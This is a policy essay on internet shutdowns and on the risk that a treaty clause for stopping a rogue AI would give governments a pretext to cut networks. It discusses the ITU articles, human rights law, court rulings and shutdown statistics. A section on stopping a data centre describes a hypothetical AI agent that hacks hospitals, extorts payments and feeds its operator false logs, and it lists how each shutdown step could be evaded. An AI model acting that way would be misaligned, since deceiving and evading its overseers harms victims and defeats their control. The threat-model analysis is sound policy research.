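In October 2025, an outage in Cameroon also cut off the Central African Republic, which has no coast, so any traffic it sends by undersea cable must first cross a neighbour's territory. The people who lost their connection there could not vote out or sue Cameroon's government.

Schneier and Rosson list Cameroon among the major national shutdowns of that autumn. If a technical fault contributed to the outage, the case is weaker evidence of the Cameroonian government's intentions. Either way, any landlocked country that relies on one neighbour's network can lose access when that network goes down, and a government that means to cut off only its own population can accidentally cut off another country's.

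An AI emergency would make this kind of spillover harder to contest. After an election blackout, the neighbouring country can object that the dispute has nothing to do with it. If the stated danger is an AI spreading across borders, the government that caused the outage can say it was protecting the neighbour too. A treaty that let states cut their own networks would therefore need a rule on traffic passing through to other countries, because without one Cameroon's government might in practice decide whether the Central African Republic stays online.

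### Stopping a single data centre

Most plans for stopping a rogue AI would start by disconnecting something much smaller than a country. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, consider a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

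They set out six responses in order of escalation, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the firm using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
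| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Compel others to disconnect the facility | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre operator | Officials miss a connection, or lack clear legal authority |
| Cut the grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

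The row on compelled disconnection gives the best evidence that open networks are hard to disconnect. Officials would have to reach many private companies to isolate even one building, and a single missed connection could defeat the effort. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both. Disconnecting a city or a state would involve many more companies and probably many more lawsuits.

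Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the electricity could fail. They include the difficulty of finding the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites where a dangerous system could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the giant facilities where companies train their models.

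Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The US government now relies on this during shortages. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators in a heatwave so that residents could run air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. An October order authorised an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed, according to Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. So officials can already push data centres off the grid in some circumstances, but they do it expecting the computers to stay on. A power cut over a whole district might therefore take away residents' home internet while a nearby data centre keeps running.

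If the companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and regard cutting the grid connection as at best a weak backstop. Getting a court order takes time, which is dangerous if the system is spreading but also gives a judge the chance to ask for evidence. In a country where the government owns the utility and judges rarely oppose the government, officials would still have to deal with backup generators but would face few of the same legal obstacles.

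These findings apply only to the United States and to officials who want to stay within the law. Colgan and colleagues accept that in a civilisational emergency, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They also warn that disconnection is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They don't examine international coordination, so we can't tell from their paper whether several governments acting together would do better.

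### What players did in the Robot Insurgency exercise

Engineering studies can show what is possible, but not what frightened officials would ask for. RAND explored this in 2025 with Robot Insurgency, a simulated National Security Council exercise. It ran the exercise four times with different players, who had two hours to recommend a course of action to the president. Vermeer was one of the four researchers who wrote up the exercise, so it isn't fully independent of his study.

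Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level. The others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The share of officials varied widely between groups, from one person in the third to everyone in the fourth.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players found that their best options depended on who the attacker was, and that many of those options excluded one another. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.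 If a rogue AI had done it, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. By Vermeer's rough estimate, hitting a tenth of the earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 nuclear detonations, which other nuclear powers might mistake for a first strike. All four groups also said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

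Attributing the crisis to an AI thus turned a possible enemy into a necessary partner. A government looking for a pretext could find this useful, because blaming an AI for unrest or sabotage could bring offers of help, perhaps including help with cutting networks, instead of the confrontation that blaming a foreign state invites. However, the organisers told the players for certain that AI agents were responsible, and real governments would lack that certainty. A foreign ministry that received the same claim from a government facing mass protests would presumably want proof.

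Some of the players' preferences make it harder to tell honest emergency orders from dishonest ones. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Officials acting in good faith might therefore order a disconnection before they had evidence that an AI was involved. A lack of evidence on the first day would not prove that a government was lying, but it would be much more suspicious if there were still none a month later.

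When the players discussed shutdowns, they mostly meant switching off infected robots, vehicles and control systems, and unplugging critical infrastructure before an attacker reached it. Every group questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale, so they asked which ones were most dangerous and how to stop only those. They noted that foreign companies had made many of the machines and would have to help. RAND's account contains no recommendation to cut the public off from the internet. In one session, players feared that the AI would already have compromised ordinary telecommunications, and they wanted a secure alternative for coordinating the response.

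This is modest evidence that American officials would prefer targeted measures, at least at first. It comes from four sessions of one scenario, with small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions. RAND chose the scenario to explore a loss of control, gave the players courses of action to discuss, and reports themes from the discussions rather than votes. Nobody played a judge, a telecommunications company or an opposition leader. Above all, the players were Americans advising an American president, and a government that has already shut down the internet during an election might have very different preferences.

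RAND describes the results as an initial view and plans to repeat the exercise with more carefully developed options. A version set in a country with one dominant operator and an upcoming election would be a better test of how officials might abuse the power. The American players did raise security and civil rights concerns in the two sessions that discussed installing shutdown switches in networked products before a crisis.

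## What the law already allows, and whether courts enforce its limits

International law already lets governments cut communications for reasons of national security, so a rogue-AI clause would rarely give them a new power, though it could help them defend a shutdown in court. Judges in India, Kenya and West Africa have set limits on shutdowns, but usually too late to shorten the one being challenged.

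### What the telecommunications treaty permits

Some governments have cited Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU's constitution as authority for shutdowns. The articles closely follow clauses in a telegraph convention that a group of mostly European governments signed in St Petersburg in 1875. ITU members amended both articles in 1998, but Article 34 still begins with the right to stop "any private telegram" that may appear dangerous to the security of the state, or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Its second paragraph lets states cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds.

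This wording suits an office where clerks handle messages one at a time. A state that stops a telegram must immediately tell the office that sent it, unless doing so might endanger security. The communication itself must also be dangerous. Article 34 therefore fits a block on traffic to a dangerous server much better than a blackout, which stops millions of messages that nobody suspects.

Article 35 is wider. It lets a state suspend its international service for any reason, either in general or only for certain routes or kinds of correspondence, as long as it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. The power covers traffic "in transit" as well as outgoing and incoming traffic, so the article as written would let Cameroon cut off the Central African Republic.

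Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 sets a time limit. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility towards users, particularly for damages, and only states can use the ITU constitution's procedures for settling disputes. Article 40 comes closest to a humanitarian exemption. It gives absolute priority to communications about safety of life and to exceptionally urgent messages about epidemics from the World Health Organization. Revising Articles 34 and 35, as OHCHR suggests, would need the support of two-thirds of the delegations at an ITU conference, as would adding rogue AI to them.

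### The tests in human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Under Article 19(3), a government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to respect other people's rights or reputations or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals.

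Lawyers derive several tests from this. Legality requires a published law precise enough for people to know what it allows, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. Necessity requires the restriction to actually serve one of the listed aims. Proportionality requires the government to choose the least intrusive measure that would work and to leave the substance of the right intact, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Digital Control vs. Digital Rights* explains. By its account, a shutdown can be lawful in a real emergency, but only under strict conditions.

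Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations, including those on free expression. The state may do this only during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that it has officially proclaimed. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which obligations it has suspended and why.

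In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council unequivocally condemned measures that intentionally disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law". That qualification allows for lawful shutdowns, and a government can always argue that its shutdown was lawful. The council expressly named internet shutdowns in a 2021 resolution, and UN member states committed to refrain from them in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. None of these three texts is binding. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, advised in 2020 that states must not block connectivity in relation to peaceful assemblies. Its interpretations carry more legal weight because they concern duties that states have already accepted.

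### An order to disconnect a province

Suppose anti-government protests begin in the capital of a province of three million people. A week later, the interior ministry suspects that copies of a rogue AI are running in a data centre in the province. It orders every operator to cut mobile and fixed-line internet across the province until the threat has passed.

To pass the test of legality, the ministry would need a published law that lets it suspend service and sets conditions for doing so. An unrecorded telephone call ordering operators to suspend service would fail the test. Many telecommunications laws contain a general power to act in a public emergency, and a court might accept such a power even if the law's drafters never thought of AI.

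Judges would easily accept the stated aim, since the Covenant lists national security as a permitted one. The protests give reason to doubt that it is the real aim, but judges seldom have direct evidence of motive. They would probably learn more by asking whether the order could work.

The ministry would start to have trouble here, because cutting off phones and homes would not isolate a data centre, which usually has its own fibre connections. The ministry might answer that the AI had already copied itself onto computers in homes and offices, or was recruiting people by message. The ministry would then need some evidence, such as records of unusual traffic leaving the building.

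The ministry would also have to explain why nothing milder would do. It could disconnect the data centre alone, although Colgan and colleagues warn that officials might miss a connection. It could limit upload speeds across the province. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a limit would greatly slow the copying and still let people send text messages. If neither measure was enough, the ministry could cut the province off for two days, keep hospitals and emergency calls connected, and renew the order only on fresh evidence. An order lasting "until the threat has passed" would probably fail the proportionality test because nobody could say when that was.

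A court could reasonably accept a short, local internet shutdown on suspicion alone in the first hours, when even an honest government might have no proof. It should ask for stronger evidence at each renewal.

If the order failed under Article 19(3), the ministry might invoke Article 4. One infected data centre would hardly threaten the life of the nation, but a system disabling hospitals and power stations across the country might. The ministry would still have to show that the situation strictly required a blackout. It would also have to proclaim an emergency and explain itself to other states, which a government acting in bad faith might prefer to avoid.

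### Whether a rogue-AI clause would add anything

Sceptics can object that governments already have "national security" and need no new excuse. The ITU's constitution and the Covenant both permit restrictions on security grounds, and national laws usually do too. Many governments give no excuse at all. OHCHR could not identify an official justification for 228 shutdowns in 55 countries between 2016 and 2021, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub. In February 2025, a police superintendent in Jamui, in the Indian state of Bihar, cited no law when suspending internet services to stop rumours on social media, according to the digital rights group SFLC.in. If the sceptics are right, a rogue-AI clause would only give governments a new label for shutdowns they would order anyway.

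The reply is that an internationally endorsed ground for disconnection would help a government more than a vague one it asserts alone. A treaty might oblige states to pass laws authorising disconnection, which would make it easier for a government to pass the test of legality. If the treaty listed disconnection as a response to rogue AI, the government could also argue that other states had already accepted it as suitable. The judge would then mainly have to decide whether the danger existed, which is the question judges are least equipped to answer.

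Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different governments. A new clause would change little domestically in countries where no court has ever stopped a shutdown, but it could matter a great deal where judges have begun to reject general appeals to security.

A clause could also restrain governments if it were narrower than existing law. For example, it could require an independent technical finding, notice to other states within a day and automatic expiry after three days. A government that cited rogue AI and ignored those conditions would clearly be in breach, whereas judges have no comparable list of conditions to apply when a government cites national security. But the government could still cite national security instead, unless the treaty also ruled that out for AI incidents.

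### India's rulings and rules

On 5 August 2019, as India's government withdrew Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status, the authorities cut off internet, mobile and landline services there. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, petitioned the Supreme Court five days later, as she recalled in The Wire. The court ruled on 10 January 2020, 158 days into the shutdown.

In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the government must publish every suspension order, because people cannot challenge an order they cannot see. It ruled out indefinite suspensions and told a review committee to reconsider each order within seven working days of its previous review. Officials also had to consider less intrusive measures first. The government's lawyer had told the judges that it could not block only social media, and they replied that it should have tried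 to find out whether it could. They also reasoned that the right balance changes as an emergency passes through its stages. That principle would suit an AI incident, since officials would know much more in the second week than on the first day.

The judges did not strike down any of the orders. The government had not shown them all of its orders or fully explained local conditions, but the court said it could not ignore the possible danger to public safety. It told officials to issue new orders that followed its guidelines. The Wire complained that the judgment never explained why the court could not strike down restrictions it had found unreasonable.

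Access then returned slowly. Five days after the ruling, the authorities restored broadband for essential services. By the end of January, mobile users could reach 329 approved websites at 2G speeds, and by 24 February the list had grown to 1,674. On 4 March officials opened all websites to mobile users, still at 2G. Bhasin wrote that connectivity "came in doses like charity after a court verdict". The verdict probably helped restore access, although the government had told the court it was already considering relaxing the restrictions.

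In spring 2020, three petitioners returned to the Supreme Court of India to ask for 4G internet in Jammu and Kashmir. India was under a pandemic lockdown, and they argued that 2G was too slow for online lessons and medical information. The government replied that there had been 108 terrorist incidents since August 2019. In *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), the judges observed that the orders restricting internet speed covered the whole territory without explaining why every district needed them. They accepted that the petitioners' case would merit consideration "in normal circumstances", but said they could not ignore cross-border terrorism. They referred the question to a special committee led by the Home Secretary, the most senior official in the central government's security ministry.

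This decision supports the reply to the substitution argument. The government had not shown that slow internet was necessary in every district, but the judges left the matter to officials because they considered the foreign threat grave enough. The petitioners could at least argue about the threat, since the government had listed attacks by date, place and number of casualties. They would have had no such list if the government had relied on a classified finding about an AI.

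The authorities restored 4G on 5 February 2021, almost nine months after the second ruling. Internet Society's *Regional shutdown* counts 213 days without internet and 550 days of partial or no connectivity. The first figure appears to include the weeks when residents could reach only approved sites. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which had helped the petitioners, believed the government acted to pre-empt another Supreme Court hearing, according to National Herald's *4G Mubarak, says J&K after 4G connection restored after 551 days*. The foundation offered no direct proof, but if it was right, the prospect of another hearing persuaded the government to restore 4G after two judgments had failed to.

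India has since written much of the *Bhasin* ruling into law. Under the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, officials must publish each order with its reasons, define the area and the type of service, and limit the suspension to 15 days. Before suspending service, they must consider whether any other reasonable means would work. A committee of three senior officials, none of them a judge, must review the order within five days and may set it aside. The rules set no deadline for publishing an order and don't stop officials from issuing a new one when the old one expires.

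Indian states have complied unevenly. Human Rights Watch's *India* found that 18 of the country's 28 states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of those 18 did not publish their orders. States used shutdowns 54 times over protests and 37 times to stop cheating in exams. SFLC.in reviewed orders from 2025 and early 2026 and found that most states still did not publish theirs proactively. Officials in Uttar Pradesh, Manipur and Assam relied on the old telegraph law or the rules made under it, although the 2024 rules had replaced them. In Assam, some orders ran "until further orders", which the Supreme Court had ruled impermissible five years earlier.

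Other limits have had some effect. Most states now put an end date on their orders, and orders in Jammu and Kashmir have become more precise. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* describes orders there that name a radius or particular mobile phone towers and distinguish 2G from faster data. The stated reasons are still vague, citing "anti-national elements" and misuse of social media. Officials seem more willing to accept limits on the form of an order than to justify it in public.

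### How long courts took elsewhere

The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human rights complaints against the bloc's governments and has ruled against several of them over internet shutdowns. An association of internet users and its president, Ndiaga Gueye, brought a case against Senegal. On 14 May 2025, the court found that shutdowns there in June and July 2023 had violated freedom of expression, access to information and the right to work (ECOWAS Court of Justice, *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*, 2025).

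Senegal had argued that it needed the shutdowns to curb subversive messages and so protect public order and national security. The court answered that such measures need a clear legal framework and must be necessary and proportionate, The Gambia Journal reported. So at least one court will not accept "national security" as a sufficient answer. A rogue-AI clause in a treaty, backed by national law, might go some way towards providing a clear legal framework, but the government would still have to prove necessity and proportionality.

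The remedy was modest. The court ordered Senegal to refrain from unlawful or arbitrary shutdowns and awarded Gueye 250,000 CFA francs (about €380) for the loss of his right to work. By then, voters had replaced the government that cut the internet. The press freedom group CPJ noted that the same government had cut it again in February 2024, after a presidential election was postponed.

The same court's earlier cases were similar. In 2020 it ruled against Togo over internet shutdowns in 2017 (Access Now, *ECOWAS Court upholds digital rights, rules 2017 internet shutdowns in Togo illegal*), and it ordered the country to pay a fine, according to Toussi, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company removed one of the president's tweets. The court declared the block unlawful in 2022, about six months after it ended,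 according to EFF (2022). Guinea shut down the internet and blocked social media around two votes in 2020, and Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea* reports that the claimants sought judgment by default because the government had filed no defence.

Kenyan campaigners tried to stop the next shutdown instead. Seven organisations sued over three internet restrictions in 2023 and 2024, including one during the protests of 25 June 2024, Mwananchi reported. On 14 May 2025, the day of the Senegal ruling, a High Court judge barred the government, the regulator and the operators Safaricom and Airtel from disrupting access until the court had heard the full case, according to TechCabal's *Kenya bars Safaricom, Airtel, regulator from future internet shutdowns* (2025). He also told them to preserve relevant documents and correspondence, Tech-ish (2025) reported. These records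 could help the campaigners establish who ordered the earlier restrictions, and why.

An order that binds operators gives them a reason to refuse a minister's instruction. Ugandan companies had no such reason in January 2026. But the Kenyan order forbids the parties only from "unlawfully" causing a wholesale shutdown, according to Maina's *Kenyan High Court Halts Internet Shutdowns Amid Civil Liberties Lawsuit*. If Kenya joined a treaty that authorised disconnection in an AI emergency and passed a matching law, the government could argue that such a shutdown was lawful and that the order did not apply.

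| Restriction | How long it lasted | Time from its start to the first reported court order | Still in force at that point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipur, India, from May 2023 | Months, with renewals every five days | 5 weeks | Yes |
| Jammu and Kashmir, 2019–21 | 550 days, full or partial | 5 months | Yes |
| Kenya, 25 June 2024 | Less than a day | Nearly 11 months | No |
| Nigeria's Twitter block, 2021–22 | 7 months | 13 months | No |
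| Senegal, June and July 2023 | Several days at a time | Nearly 2 years | No |
| Togo, 2017 | Several days at a time | Nearly 3 years | No |

Only the two Indian courts acted while people were still offline, and neither ended the shutdown. In Manipur, SFLC.in found that officials responded to the High Court by reactivating some towers in unaffected districts, but most people still had no meaningful access. The other rulings may deter later shutdowns, but there are too few cases to measure that. Uganda's election blackout and the Delhi suspension in July 2026 were so short that both could have ended before even India's five-day deadline for review by officials.

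Courts can act faster when they grant interim relief, which preserves people's position until a full hearing. On 25 June 2025, Kenya's communications regulator told broadcasters to stop live coverage of protests. A judge suspended the directive the same day and ordered the restoration of any signals already cut, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. He did not have to decide the whole constitutional question first. Lawyers could seek the same relief during an internet shutdown, if they could still reach one another and the court.

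A judge would be more cautious about ending a shutdown if the government claimed that reconnecting the region might release a dangerous AI. Automatic expiry, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, would help because officials would have to go to court for more time. But officials in Manipur renewed the shutdown every five days with a copy of the same justification, so a useful rule would also require new evidence for each renewal.

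### Bangladesh's ban

Bangladesh tried a simpler limit by prohibiting shutdowns altogether. During the 2024 uprising, the government repeatedly cut the internet. OONI's *The Longest Silence* reconstructs these disruptions from network measurements. After the government fell, an interim administration rewrote the telecommunications law. On 24 December 2025, its council of advisers approved an ordinance that permanently prohibits internet and telecommunications shutdowns "under any circumstances", according to the state news agency, BSS (2025). DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026) reports that an adviser in the administration announced in February 2026 that the state no longer had legal authority to shut down the internet.

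A court could apply a ban of this kind much more easily than a proportionality test. The judge would only have to establish that the government had ordered a shutdown, without weighing secret evidence or deciding how dangerous an AI was.

The ban's standing is less certain than its wording suggests. The administration gave the public ten days to comment on a draft, then revised it without further consultation. In its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics, investors and rights groups, called the ban the only discernible improvement and complained that the final text was still not public. It also criticised the ordinance for creating a new surveillance body under a council chaired by the home secretary.

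An interim government's ordinance lasts only if an elected parliament approves it. The new parliament passed the telecommunications bill by voice vote on 9 April 2026 without amendment, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026). The report does not mention shutdowns, so it is unclear from this source whether the absolute wording survived. By September, Bangladesh was implementing the amendments. Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases Policy Brief on Independent Regulation for Bangladesh’s Digital Future*, describes the coalition's call for a regulator free from political influence, and for written reasons and accessible judicial review whenever a decision affects fundamental rights.

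The political direction has since become less favourable. In November 2026, Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh* urged the government to restore safeguards that "have been stripped away" from the country's digital reforms. The same month, Amnesty International USA's *Bangladesh* (2026) warned that proposed changes to online speech laws would give the authorities wide and arbitrary powers to police content. Neither warning shows that the government has repealed the shutdown ban, but a government that cannot cut the internet may rely more on removing posts and prosecuting the people who write them.

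No court has yet had to apply Bangladesh's ban on shutdowns in a crisis. The ban has no exception for a real catastrophe, so if copies of a rogue AI were spreading through the country's data centres, officials might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving the networks up. They could first try to stop the model or isolate a single building, which a court might not regard as a shutdown. A treaty that required members to be able to disconnect whole regions would conflict with the ban. To join, Bangladesh would have to refuse that obligation or create an exception, and an exception would give the government a lawful ground for shutdowns that it now appears to lack.

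## What the counts and statistical studies of shutdowns show

Access Now recorded 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, most of them during armed conflicts or protests. Statistical studies find that governments are many times more likely to cut off a whole country on the day of an election or a coup than on an ordinary day. This is good evidence that politics drives many shutdowns, but we can't infer from it how many more there would be if governments could also cite a rogue AI as a reason.

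### How Access Now counts

Access Now combines network measurements with news reports, official orders and accounts from local partners. Its staff check each case by hand and count only those that lasted more than an hour and that they can attribute to a specific cause.

Shutdown counts measure decisions to cut access rather than individual outages. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* explains that disruptions with the same circumstances, justification, method and perpetrator usually count as one shutdown. A planned month of cuts for school exams therefore adds one to the total, while ten snap decisions during protests add ten. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 covered 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. A shutdown counts once whether it lasts two hours or a year.

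If a shutdown continues past 31 December, Access Now counts it again in the new year because leaders are still choosing to keep it in place. Of the 313 shutdowns counted in 2025, 54 were already running when the year began, so only about 259 were new. The annual total can therefore rise as old shutdowns accumulate, even if governments order no more new ones than before.

Access Now also revises its counts for earlier years as it gets new information, and it has been adding long-running platform blocks it had missed. Its figures of 304 shutdowns for 2024 and 289 for 2023 include such revisions. It has had less time to add missed shutdowns to the 2025 figure, so the true increase may be larger than the published one.

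The dataset would be especially useful for studying pretexts because it has separate columns for the actual cause of a shutdown, as Access Now judges it, and the government's stated justification. If a government blamed a rogue AI for an election blackout, the first column would still read "elections". The justification column has categories for national security, sabotage by third parties and technical problems but none for AI, so researchers would have to search the notes for mentions of AI. They would also have to remember that Access Now, which judges the actual cause, campaigns against all shutdowns.

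### The 2025 figures

The total rose by 3% from 2024 to 2025. Platform blocks rose much faster, from 77 to 94, and affected 40 countries. The increase in blocks was larger than the increase in the total, so full shutdowns and throttling probably became slightly less common. Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, give these triggers:

| Trigger | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
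|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six shutdowns appear under both elections and protests. About a third of the total had other triggers, such as religious holidays. A government at war already has a security reason to cut communications, so a rogue-AI provision would probably add little. It would be more useful as a pretext during a protest or an election, when the obvious explanation for a shutdown is that the government fears its people.

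Access Now found that 70 shutdowns in 21 countries coincided with grave human rights abuses, including murder, torture and apparent war crimes. It counted a shutdown only if the abuse happened in the same area and period. This overlap alone doesn't prove that anyone ordered a shutdown to hide abuse, but it is a good reason to investigate.

Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns linked to protests. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety. They gave no public reason for the other two-thirds, so a rogue-AI claim would not have replaced an existing justification. Some of these governments might start giving reasons, however, if they had a more respectable one.

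Myanmar had the most recorded shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65, Pakistan with 20, Russia with 19 and Iran with 11. Myanmar and India accounted for just over half of the world total. The ranking depends partly on how easily people can document shutdowns. India's shutdowns are easier to find because the government must publish its orders, while Access Now thinks hundreds of local shutdowns in Myanmar have gone unrecorded in recent years. Access Now's figure for Russia covers only a small part of the hundreds or thousands of disruptions reported there. China had just two recorded shutdowns, which reflects its everyday censorship and the serious threats facing people who report shutdowns.

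### Why the total is not a count of government orders

Access Now's count includes shutdowns caused by foreign armies, armed groups and hackers. An airstrike on a power station can count, as can a cyberattack on an internet provider. It recorded 18 cross-border shutdowns in 2025. Israel caused seven of them in Gaza, and Russian missile strikes on energy infrastructure caused three in Ukraine. Ukrainian hackers caused two in Russia, and another hacker group caused one in Yemen. Thai authorities caused three by cutting services to Myanmar and Cambodia, and Chinese authorities caused one in Myanmar. Access Now attributes the last, an outage in the Central African Republic, to Cameroon.

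In Myanmar, the military regime imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns. Eight other perpetrators, including resistance forces, imposed the remaining 19, three of which were the Thai and Chinese cuts. Subtracting all the cross-border shutdowns and the other 16 in Myanmar leaves at most 279 of the 313 that a government could have imposed within its own territory. That is still a large number, and it is the better starting point for a question about government powers, because a treaty clause gives no legal cover to perpetrators such as hackers.

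The country figures also count each shutdown where people lost access, regardless of who caused it. Russia's total of 19 therefore includes the two attacks by Ukrainian hackers but excludes the three shutdowns that Russia caused in Ukraine.

Not all the governments on the list are authoritarian. Access Now counted Albania's one-year ban on TikTok, Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks under EU sanctions, and TikTok's 14-hour suspension in the United States under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. People may reasonably disagree about whether these cases belong in the same total as a blackout during a massacre.

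### Why other trackers get different results

The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* records 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over seven years. Access Now counted 906 in the last three of those years alone.

A likely reason is that the Internet Society records fewer kinds of shutdown than Access Now, although both define the term in the same words. Its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* excludes disruptions caused by malicious activity and counts a block on a service only if the block is nationwide and the service is among the country's ten most popular. The Internet Society records no shutdowns in North America, so it evidently did not count the TikTok suspension.

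*Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society and the Venezuelan digital rights group Conexion Segura y Libre, reports 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, compared with Access Now's 11. The Internet Society seems to count separately many of the cuts that Access Now combines into one decision. Depending on the source it used, a newspaper could accurately report that exam shutdowns are a minor problem or that they are the most common kind.

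The two trackers can also disagree about whether a shutdown happened. When Cameroon lost much of its connectivity in October 2025, operators blamed a fault at the landing station of an undersea cable. Access Now concluded from the quick recovery that someone had tampered with the cable. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre treat the case as unresolved, noting both the operators' explanation and the activists' allegations. Quick recovery seems weak evidence on its own, since engineers can repair some faults quickly.

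The Internet Society has better data on how long shutdowns last. Across all seven years, 70.8% ended within a day and 95.4% within 30 days. Of national shutdowns, 83.1% ended within a day, and the longest lasted 102 days. Many blocks on particular services also end quickly, but those still active have been in place for a median of more than 900 days.

These durations suggest a way to test a government's claim that a shutdown is meant to stop a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher expects that clearing a hostile system from people's computers could take a long time. If a government cut the internet for one day around a vote and then declared the AI defeated, it would need to explain how it had found all the copies so fast. A years-long block on WhatsApp would raise a different doubt, because a program can spread without WhatsApp.

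The Internet Society's data are less helpful on motive. The largest category, with 389 cases, is "government action", which researchers use when they cannot confidently identify a more specific reason. The number of these cases fell from 119 in 2019 to 22 in 2025, perhaps because governments changed their behaviour or because researchers find it harder to work out the reasons for older shutdowns.

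### What outage measurements can detect

Network measurements avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone reporting a shutdown. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA) at Georgia Tech looks for drops in three signals: the routes that networks announce to one another, responses to test messages sent to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses, and stray traffic that reaches a large set of unused addresses. A country that has gone offline stops sending this stray traffic.

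A drop in all three signals is strong evidence that a country has lost its connection, but it doesn't show why. IODA also detects outages less reliably on mobile networks, where many phones share one public address, so it can miss local mobile shutdowns, the most common kind in India.

Monitors can disagree even about a nationwide blackout. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that three monitoring services estimated the connectivity or traffic remaining during Iran's shutdown of 28 February 2026 at about 4%, about 1% and less than 0.1%. The services measure different things, and all three figures describe a near-total cut. But a law that let a government reduce traffic to 5% of normal, for example, would need to specify whose measurement counted.

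### When governments cut access

*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) combines Access Now's records with IODA's measurements to compare deliberate shutdowns with spontaneous outages, such as cable breaks and power failures. It covers only events that disconnected people across a whole country between January 2018 and August 2021. The data include 219 shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries.

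The number of shutdowns depends heavily on what counts as one shutdown. In the merged data, only 45 of Access Now's 82 national shutdowns matched an outage that IODA had recorded, but those 45 corresponded to 152 separate outages. Many of these outages were repeated cuts during exams or after Myanmar's coup.

Bischof and colleagues then calculated the chance that a country would have a shutdown or a spontaneous outage on a given day:

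| Event that day | Chance of a shutdown | Chance of a spontaneous outage |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 28.6% | 0% |
| Election | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Protest | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| None of that kind | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A shutdown was about 16 times more likely on an election day than on other days, nine times more likely on a protest day and almost 300 times more likely on the day of a coup. The coup figure is uncertain because the data include only seven coups, and the protest figures cover only 2018 and 2019. But the overall pattern also held when the researchers compared each country with itself over time, so it is not explained only by unstable countries having both more protests and more shutdowns.

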